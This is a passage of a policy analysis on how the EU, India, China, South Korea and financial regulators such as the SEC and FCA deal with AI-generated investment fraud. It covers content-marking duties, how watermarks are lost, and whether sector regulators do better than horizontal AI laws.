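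South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies to companies that offer AI products and services. They must tell users that a product relies on generative AI, and make realistic synthetic images, sound and video recognisable as such. People who only use the product to make a video, which would include most fraudsters, have no duty under the act. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), for failing to notify users or disobeying a correction order, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. The act's list of "high-impact" uses includes loan screening but, like the EU's list, does not name investment advice.

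### How marks work and how they get lost

A visible label is text, an icon or a spoken notice, and anyone can crop or cut it out. The two main kinds of hidden mark are metadata and watermarks. Metadata can record that AI made the file, and a digital signature shows whether anyone has altered that record. To add a watermark, the generator changes the content itself, adjusting pixels or sound in a pattern too faint for people to notice. A detector that knows the pattern then looks for it.

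In June 2026 the European Commission published a voluntary code on how to meet the EU duties to mark and label AI-generated content (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), the code treats no single marking method as reliable enough, so most signatories will need at least two, usually signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Text under 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, needs no watermark, and most chat messages are shorter than that.

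Filming a deepfake as it plays on a laptop creates a new file with its own metadata and none of the original's. Signing the original metadata does not help, because a signature can only reveal changes to a record that is still there. A good watermark may survive because it is part of the picture, but filming at an angle or in poor light weakens it.

Editing can also remove a watermark, since cropping, compression and changes of speed all damage the pattern. In 2023 a research team led by Xuandong Zhao showed that adding noise to an image and having an AI model rebuild it could remove the invisible watermarks they tested while keeping the picture's quality. Newer watermarks may resist this better. Article 50 requires marks to be robust only as far as is technically feasible, so a provider does not automatically break the law when someone defeats its mark.

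A fraudster can also choose a tool that adds no mark. Many image, voice and video models are free to download, and a person who runs one on his own computer can delete the marking step from the code. Article 50 covers open-source AI systems, but not companies that release only a model. The European Commission merely encourages those companies to build in marking. Better watermarks would not help, because a fraudster needs only one tool that omits them.

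A live face swap on a video call may leave no file to mark. The Commission accepts that marking may not be feasible for live content that nobody records, provided the people present know that AI is involved. Someone posing as a chief executive to a finance officer would not meet that condition, because the officer would not know.

### Whether platforms show the labels

A provider complies with the EU rules if anyone who wants to can check a video for its hidden mark. Few people who see a share tip while scrolling will run the video through a detector, so in practice warning investors depends on platforms reading the marks and displaying a label.

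Tests in 2025 found that online platforms seldom labelled AI-generated content. In October the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with its provenance metadata intact to eight large platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the video's description, where few viewers would see it. The same month Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported that five platforms had correctly labelled about 30% of the 516 AI-generated posts it had put on them.

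Both tests came before the Indian rules and Article 50 took effect, so platforms may do better now. But the Washington Post left the metadata in place, which a careful fraudster would not do. Its result shows that platforms ignored marks they could have read, and shows little about how well they would find fakes with the marks removed.

### One fake advert, from generator to platform

Suppose a fraud ring outside Europe uses an online video generator to make a fake video of the chief executive of a German fund manager recommending a fund that does not exist. The ring removes the video's metadata and buys Instagram adverts to show it in Germany.

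The company that runs the generator is a provider and must mark the video. An authority could fine it for omitting the mark or making it needlessly fragile, but not for the fraud. If it built the generator on another company's model, the model's maker has no duty under Article 50. The AI Office would be responsible for the generator if one company or group made both the model and the generator. Otherwise, a national authority would be responsible.

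The ring is a deployer and must label the advert. If a German authority could find the ring, it could fine it for not doing so. A freelance editor working under the ring's control is not a separate deployer, but an advertising agency that decides how to use AI in the advert is. The cloned executive and her firm have no duty to label it because they did not use the system.

Instagram has no duty under the AI Act if it only displays the video. If Meta's own advertising tool generated the video, Meta would be a provider and would have to mark it. The Commission "strongly encouraged" platforms to preserve marks and help people detect AI content. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks, and its list of possible measures includes prominent markings on realistic fakes, whether or not AI made them. Fines under that act can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, but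 one missed advert would hardly prove a systemic failure.

The other three countries would divide the duties differently if the ring showed the same advert there. The table assumes that the generator's operator falls under each country's law.

| Actor | EU | India | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video generator | Mark the output, or face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Label the output and add permanent metadata, or lose the safe harbour | Add a visible label and a hidden record, or face penalties under other laws | Make the output recognisable as AI, or face a fine of up to 30 million won for disobeying a correction order |
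| Fraud ring | Label the advert, or face the same maximum as the generator | Declare the upload as AI-generated, or risk losing the account | Declare and label the video, or face penalties under other laws | No duty under the AI Basic Act |
| Platform | No duty under the AI Act, but the largest must reduce systemic risks | Ask the advertiser, verify the answer, label the video and obey removal orders, or lose the safe harbour | Look for the hidden record and label the video, or face penalties under other laws | No duty if it only displays the video |

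Indian platforms must also warn users at least every three months that breaking platform rules can lead to immediate suspension, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content, takedown timelines reduced* (2026). These warnings are unlikely to deter a fraudster who expects to abandon the account within days.

A German investor could lose her savings to this advert even though the generator and Instagram had both complied with the EU's AI Act. The generator marked the video, the ring removed the metadata, and Instagram did not have to look for the watermark. Even if Instagram had found the watermark and labelled the video, she would have learned only that AI made it, and an honest fund manager's advert with an AI presenter would carry the same label.

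## Do sector regulators govern AI misuse better than horizontal AI laws?

The investor who lost her savings to the fake German fund manager might have fared no better with a securities regulator than with the AI Act. BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, can warn the public about an unauthorised fund and order whoever runs it to stop. But the investor could not get her money back unless someone found the fraud ring. Whether sector regulators do better than horizontal AI laws depends partly on whether the aim is to warn the public and stop fraud or to recover victims' money.

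### What "better" could mean

"Better" could mean stronger deterrence (fewer people attempt the misuse), greater speed (someone stops it sooner), higher recovery (victims get back a larger share of their lost money) or wider coverage (some authority has the power to act against a larger share of misuse).

An approach can do well on one measure and badly on another. A regulator can publish a warning about a fake firm within days, but the warning returns no money to victims. SEBI first warned Avadhut Sathe's academy about its videos 31 months before ordering it to refund students, and the academy may be unable to pay. Deterrence is hard to measure because fraud that a rule prevents leaves no cases to count.

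### The case for sector regulators

The argument for relying on securities regulators has three premises:

1. Fraud is illegal whatever tool the fraudster uses, so existing law already covers AI misuse.
2. Securities regulators have the licences, data and expertise to enforce that law.
3. They have brought cases since 2024, while governments were still phasing in horizontal AI laws.

The heads of the SEC and the FCA both hold this view. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said in a March 2026 speech that the agency's mandate to protect investors is "technology neutral" and that "misconduct remains misconduct, regardless of the medium" (*SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets*, 2026). He was speaking for himself, not the Commission. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025) reports that three months earlier he had rebuffed the Investor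 Advisory Committee's proposal on AI disclosure because companies must already report anything material. Two other commissioners were also sceptical, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address*.

In the same month, Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, reaffirmed that the regulator would not write AI-specific rules because the technology changes "every three to six months". He said the FCA would intervene only in "egregious failures that are not dealt with" (BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*). Its chair, Ashley Alder, called the FCA's principles-based approach critical to keeping pace with change (International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase*). Matthew Connell of the Personal Finance Society, a professional body for British financial advisers, likewise said that good governance could deal with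 the risks without AI-specific regulation (CII's *PFS welcomes Treasury Select Committee’s report on AI in financial services*).

In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), the American judge Frank Easterbrook argued against treating the internet as a separate field of law. He said a course on "the law of the horse" would cover people who sell horses, race them and get kicked by them, but miss the general principles of contract and injury that decide those cases. His argument doesn't fully support leaving AI misuse to securities regulators, because securities law is itself a specialised field. Taken strictly, it favours ordinary fraud law, which any prosecutor can use.

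### Is existing fraud law enough?

Existing securities law is mostly enough to deal with lies. The SEC charged the Morocoin clubs without relying on the deepfakes in their adverts, and it would have charged Presto in the same way if the company's exaggerated claims had been about a mechanical device instead of AI. A new AI offence would have added little to either case.

Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, replied to Easterbrook in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) that general rules depend on physical facts that technology can change. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child and refuse to sell him pornography, but a website cannot. The same ban therefore stops working online unless someone redesigns the website or the law. Deepfakes have a similar effect on fraud law. The ban on impersonation still applies, but investors can no longer rely on a familiar face and voice, and investigators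 may have no real person to trace.

Existing fraud law also does not cover harm without deceit. A general-purpose chatbot that tells a cautious saver to put everything into one share may have deceived nobody. The premise that fraud is illegal regardless of the tool used does not resolve this case, which depends on whether the developer needs a licence.

### What licences, data and expertise achieve

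A licensing regulator can look for problems before anyone complains. The FCA has detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial companies, and lawyers expect it to act on them, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. These firms have a strong reason to cooperate because the FCA can restrict or end their business. Cryptoaiml's operators lacked that incentive because they had no licence.

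Securities regulators have access to trading data, an advantage that a general AI authority would find hard to copy. SEBI could test a homemaker's claim in a video that she had made ₹1 crore by trading options because it could look up her trades. An authority that could examine only the video might have confirmed that the footage was genuine and missed the false claim.

But regulators do not always use the data they hold, as the SEC's delay over the two sham education foundations shows. Better software may shorten such delays. Atkins said that the SEC set up an AI task force in August 2025 and that its tools include some for detecting misconduct and reviewing disclosures. He added that an algorithm's finding cannot be the sole basis for an enforcement action, so staff will still have to investigate whatever the software flags.

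Expertise in markets is also different from expertise in AI. The FCA is trying to acquire both, and its October guidance drew on tests that firms ran with it, according to the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026). This helps the FCA judge a bank's chatbot but gives it no authority over a company that makes video generators.

The case for sector regulators is weakest for companies outside their powers. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for social media platforms and technology providers as well as financial firms, but the FCA can enforce those expectations only where a legal duty supports them.

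An industry may also find it easier to capture an agency that oversees nobody else, as Jonathan Macey argued in *Organizational Design and Political Control of Administrative Agencies* (1992). This is a reason to worry about enforcement against AI-washing by large listed companies or brokers, but much less so about enforcement against AI impersonation of executives, because the licensed firms whose names fraudsters steal want the regulator to act.

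### What the cases prove

The SEC brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, more than two years before Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply. But most of the well-known cases are American, and the United States has no horizontal AI law to compare with the SEC's enforcement. Regulators elsewhere with suitable rules have no comparable record on AI-washing, so the cases are evidence about one active agency rather than sector regulators in general.

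Case counts are also a poor measure of losses prevented. If a regulator brings 10 cases in a year with 100 frauds and 20 cases the next year, when there are 400 frauds, its caseload has doubled but the share of frauds it pursues has fallen from 10% to 5%. Nobody can calculate this share for the SEC because the real number of frauds is unknown.

Enforcement also varies with an agency's leadership. The SEC brought 24% fewer actions of all kinds in fiscal year 2026 than the year before. Maxwell Velikodny, writing for the New York State Bar Association, expects the SEC under its new leadership to be more lenient towards ambiguous or aspirational AI claims. Politics also affects horizontal laws. The EU postponed its high-risk duties by 16 months before they had begun.

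Velikodny strongly supports sector enforcement, but he disagrees with Atkins about how much existing rules can do on their own. In *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets* (2026), he argues that the SEC is "uniquely positioned" to act against AI-washing and should treat every unsubstantiated AI claim as material. He also wants the SEC to demand audit trails for algorithms and to seek "algorithmic disgorgement", which makes a firm give up a model or algorithm as well as money.

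Audit trails would have made Presto's true automation rate easier to establish. Automatic materiality is harder to defend, because the Supreme Court refused to replace its reasonable-investor test with a fixed rule in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) and *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011). It would treat a bank that exaggerated the chatbot on its help page as having misled investors on an important point, even if no investor cared. Disgorging an algorithm would achieve little in the clearest cases of AI-washing, where no working algorithm exists.

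### The Treasury Committee's criticism

In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), the British parliament's Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA, accused the authorities of a "wait-and-see approach" to AI and said they were not "doing enough" (HFW's *AI in financial services*). The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, doubted that the financial system was ready for a major AI-related incident (Burges Salmon's *The Treasury Committee's report into AI in financial services*).

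The committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how existing rules apply to AI. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties" by then. Designation would let the financial regulators set requirements for suppliers whose failure could disrupt many banks at once.

All three authorities rejected the "wait and see" label in replies published on 16 April (Wiles, *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*, 2026). The FCA said its rules on conduct, governance and consumer protection already apply to AI. The Bank pointed to its 2023 principles on managing risky models and its research on whether AI trading agents might all sell at once in a crisis. The Treasury said it was still gathering evidence but expected its first decisions on designation in 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses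 to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026).

Events have partly supported both sides. The FCA published its guidance on 19 October, about ten weeks before the committee's deadline, so it was not simply waiting. But the law firm Latham & Watkins, whose account appears in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), says firms had found it hard to see how existing rules apply to AI in untested situations. Firms would have had less need for the guidance if the rules had been as clear as the FCA implied. The FCA has been slower to act on chatbots outside its perimeter. *AI tests UK financial regulations' scope along with firms' cyber defenses* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the FCA had not responded by 8 September, two months after the Mills Review called for changes there.

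The committee mainly asked the authorities to make fuller use of financial regulation, although its criticism is often cited as a reason for AI-specific law. Its January requests also concerned firms and their suppliers much more than impostors. Even if the FCA had met them all, fraudsters could still have impersonated a fund manager.

### The case for horizontal laws

Supporters of horizontal laws reason as follows:

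1. The same generators, chat apps and advertising systems serve every kind of fraud.
2. Duties therefore belong on the companies that make or spread the content, who are fewer and easier to find than the fraudsters.
3. One rule for every industry avoids gaps between regulators.

Some American scholars have argued for central authorities on similar grounds. Ryan Calo's *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014) proposed a body that would build up technical knowledge and advise other agencies, so that each did not have to learn about the same machines separately. Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) proposed an agency that would test certain algorithms before companies could sell them, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. Calo's commission could help the SEC without replacing it, while Tutt's agency would take over some decisions.

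In the United States, a lack of common rules has also led states to propose their own. Velikodny counts more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures since January 2025 and quotes the legal scholar Kevin Frazier's warning that fifty different regimes would make the country less competitive. That is an argument for one national rule instead of many state ones, and Congress could write such a rule for a single industry as easily as for all of them.

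*The Future of Agentic AI*, published in March 2026 by Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), gives the clearest official account of gaps between regulators. The DRCF brings together the FCA and the authorities for competition, data protection and communications. An agent that plans and acts across several services can trigger duties under all four bodies of law at once, which exposes gaps that sector-based regulation "was not built to address", according to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*. The DRCF states that its paper does not indicate any member's policy. The four regulators agree that existing law already applies to agents, according to Ashurst's *Exploring risk and regulatory remits in the emerging landscape of agentic AI*. An agent can therefore be subject to several sets of rules and still do harm that no single regulator is responsible for preventing.

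### Do duties on makers and platforms work?

The same software can copy a fund manager's face or a doctor's, and a generator that marks its output will mark both. But many investment frauds, such as the one alleged in Cryptoaiml, do not require AI-generated content, and fraudsters who do use it can ignore the duty to label it.

A labelling rule that only honest people obey could help fraudsters. *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), by Gordon Pennycook, Adam Bear and colleagues, reports a similar problem with news headlines. When the researchers attached warnings to some false headlines, participants rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than a control group did, apparently because they assumed that someone had checked them. Investors who get used to labels on honest advisers' AI videos may likewise trust an unlabelled fake more, though the effect may not carry over from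 headlines to videos of fund managers. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified. That favours tools such as India's "@valid" payment addresses, which identify genuine firms and don't depend on fraudsters to label themselves.

The responsible companies are much easier to find for platforms than for video generators, because a few platforms carry most of the adverts, while anyone can download a free video model. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron expected federal agencies to play only a limited role against deepfakes, and favoured giving platforms immunity only if they take reasonable steps against unlawful uses.

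Their proposal is a platform law and, like the rule behind Spain's fine on X, does not need to define AI. People who want platforms to have duties over the content they spread are therefore often arguing for advertising rules. An AI law is a poor place for those rules because a scam advert with a real photograph and a false quotation can cost victims as much money as a deepfake.

Horizontal laws also have gaps. The AI Act's high-risk list leaves out investment advice, and the Act splits supervision between several authorities.

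A general authority would also need to know the market. Cary Coglianese argues in *Regulating Machine Learning: The Challenge of Heterogeneity* (2023) that uses of machine learning vary too much for a single set of detailed rules. To decide whether a chatbot's investment recommendation suited a 34-year-old who wants to buy a flat, an official must understand volatility, fees and tax allowances. An authority could employ people who do, but it would need other specialists for medicine and recruitment. Legislators can also have a sector regulator enforce a horizontal law, as the AI Act does for banks, though that is partly sector regulation.

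### Dividing the work

The third position is that sector regulators should police what people do to investors, while general law binds developers and platforms. In *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer defend a version of it. They argue that the strictest rules should apply to concrete high-risk uses rather than the underlying model, and that developers should have content moderation duties like those of platforms. Kewlani and Sisodia want platforms to share liability for AI-enabled fraud and a body to coordinate Indian ministries.

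The FCA opposes AI-specific rules, but it welcomed the government's plan to bring AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act in its April reply to the committee, according to Regulation Tomorrow. These positions are consistent, because the FCA can decline to write AI rules of its own and still want Ofcom to have power over companies the FCA cannot supervise. However, the Act mainly deals with illegal content and harm to children, so Ofcom would probably not judge whether a chatbot's share tip was suitable.

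The critical third parties regime would put the most important AI developers under the existing financial regulators rather than a new one. But its purpose is to keep services running, so a designated AI company might have to prove that its systems could survive an outage without having to answer for what its chatbot tells savers.

Shared responsibility can also lead to inaction. Suppose a British pensioner answers an advert that uses a deepfake of a fund manager. Ofcom would be concerned with the platform's systems, the FCA with an unapproved promotion, the data protection authority with the use of the manager's image, and the police with the theft. Each could reasonably think another was better placed to act, and the pensioner would have to work out whom to tell.

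Dividing responsibility between regulators works best when one has information that another can make companies use. The FCA's Warning List could stop many illegal adverts, but only if platforms check it, as Ofcom's draft codes would have them do. Neither regulator could do this as well alone, because Ofcom does not know which firms are authorised and the FCA cannot supervise how platforms screen adverts.

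Honest firms, such as an advisory firm that uses an AI double, would have to follow both sets of rules. The added burden would be small for a firm already used to compliance, but it could grow if each authority required its own tests and records for the same system.

### Five cases under three kinds of rule

The table compares securities regulation, horizontal AI laws such as the EU's, and duties on platforms. Each cell shows whom the rules reach, when they apply, and what remedy they provide. Powers differ between countries, so the table describes the usual position.

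| Case | Securities regulator | Horizontal AI law | Duties on platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company falsely claims that its AI does the work | The company and its executives, usually after investors have paid. Fines, repayment and bans | Usually nobody, because the law covers AI systems and not claims about them | Usually nobody, unless the claim appears in a fraudulent advert |
| A fraudster clones an executive to recommend shares | Whoever sold, advised or traded, if investigators find them. Warnings within days, judgments often after a year or more | The generator's provider when it makes the video, and the fraudster afterwards. Marks, labels and fines, but no refund | The platform, before a paid advert runs or after a report. Blocking, removal and fines |
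| An anonymous AI finfluencer sells tips | The operator, once payment records identify them. Fines, bans and sometimes refunds | The provider and the operator, from the first video. Marks, labels and fines | The platform, usually after a report or order. Removal of posts or the account |
| A chatbot gives a poor personal recommendation | A licensed firm that uses the chatbot, at inspection or after a complaint. Fines and compensation. The position of general-purpose developers is unsettled | The provider, from the first message. It must disclose that the user is talking to AI, but need not give suitable advice | Usually nobody, because the chatbot gives the advice itself |
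| A scam advert sends people to a fake trading site | The advertiser, if investigators find them. Warnings, takedown requests and frozen assets | The provider and the advertiser, only if AI made the content. Marks, labels and fines | The platform, before the advert runs if checks work. Blocking and fines, and in a few systems money for banks or victims |

Securities regulators have their clearest advantage over horizontal AI laws when a company makes false claims about AI, because the company has an address, staff and records, and the claim itself is the offence. Horizontal laws cannot replace regulators in these cases, however well they work. The same is true of a licensed firm's chatbot, because the client has someone to complain to and the regulator can inspect the system.

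Platforms, however, are better placed than securities regulators to stop scam adverts, because they can act before anyone has paid. A regulator usually learns of an advert later and can only ask for its removal. Horizontal AI laws are useful mainly as a supplement, since a mark identifying a video as AI-generated could give the platform one more reason to examine it.

Anonymous finfluencers fall between these cases, because the outcome depends on whether payments can be traced to the operator. If the account takes payment in crypto from abroad, removing it may be the only practical remedy, and the operator can open another account.

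Investment recommendations from general-purpose chatbots are the hardest case for all three. Any real improvement for people who ask for them would have to come from a decision about whether such recommendations fall within the regulatory perimeter. Advertising and labelling rules can't replace that decision.

### Why no controlled comparison exists

A controlled comparison would need similar countries, some relying on sector regulators and others on a horizontal AI law. No such pair exists, because the EU countries, China, South Korea and India have both securities regulators and general rules on AI content. Researchers can at most compare sector regulation alone with the two combined. The EU's rules are also new, since Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply only in August 2026.

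Comparing Britain with Germany might not isolate the AI Act's effect on investment adverts, even though both have large investment markets and only Germany applies the Act. A researcher could draw random samples of investment adverts in both countries, before and after the Act's duties began, and compare how the share with cloned executives changed. But the Frankfurt court ordered Meta to stop running fake Finanzfluss adverts soon after those duties began, so a fall in Germany could be due to the court order.

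Rules in one country can also push scam adverts into others, as Taiwan's advertiser checks did. If a German rule pushed scam adverts into Britain, comparing the two countries would make the fall in Germany look twice as large as it was. For example, if each country started with 100 scam adverts and 20 moved from Germany to Britain, Germany would have 80 and Britain 120. The gap would be 40 adverts, although Germany's count had fallen by only 20 and the total had not changed.

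The data on losses are poor too. Kewlani and Sisodia report that deepfake fraud rose by 1,740% in North America and caused losses of over 200 million in the first quarter of 2025, but they cite a report from May 2023. Even an accurate percentage would be of little use without the starting number of cases, since a rise from 5 to 92 is also 1,740%.

Researchers can test individual measures more easily than whole regimes. A platform could check a random half of its new financial advertisers against a regulator's register and compare how many people each half defrauded. Meta has already tested advertiser verification, though its results became public through leaked documents. Such an experiment could show how much the checks reduce fraud, but not whether a securities regulator, a communications regulator or an AI authority would be most likely to order and enforce them.
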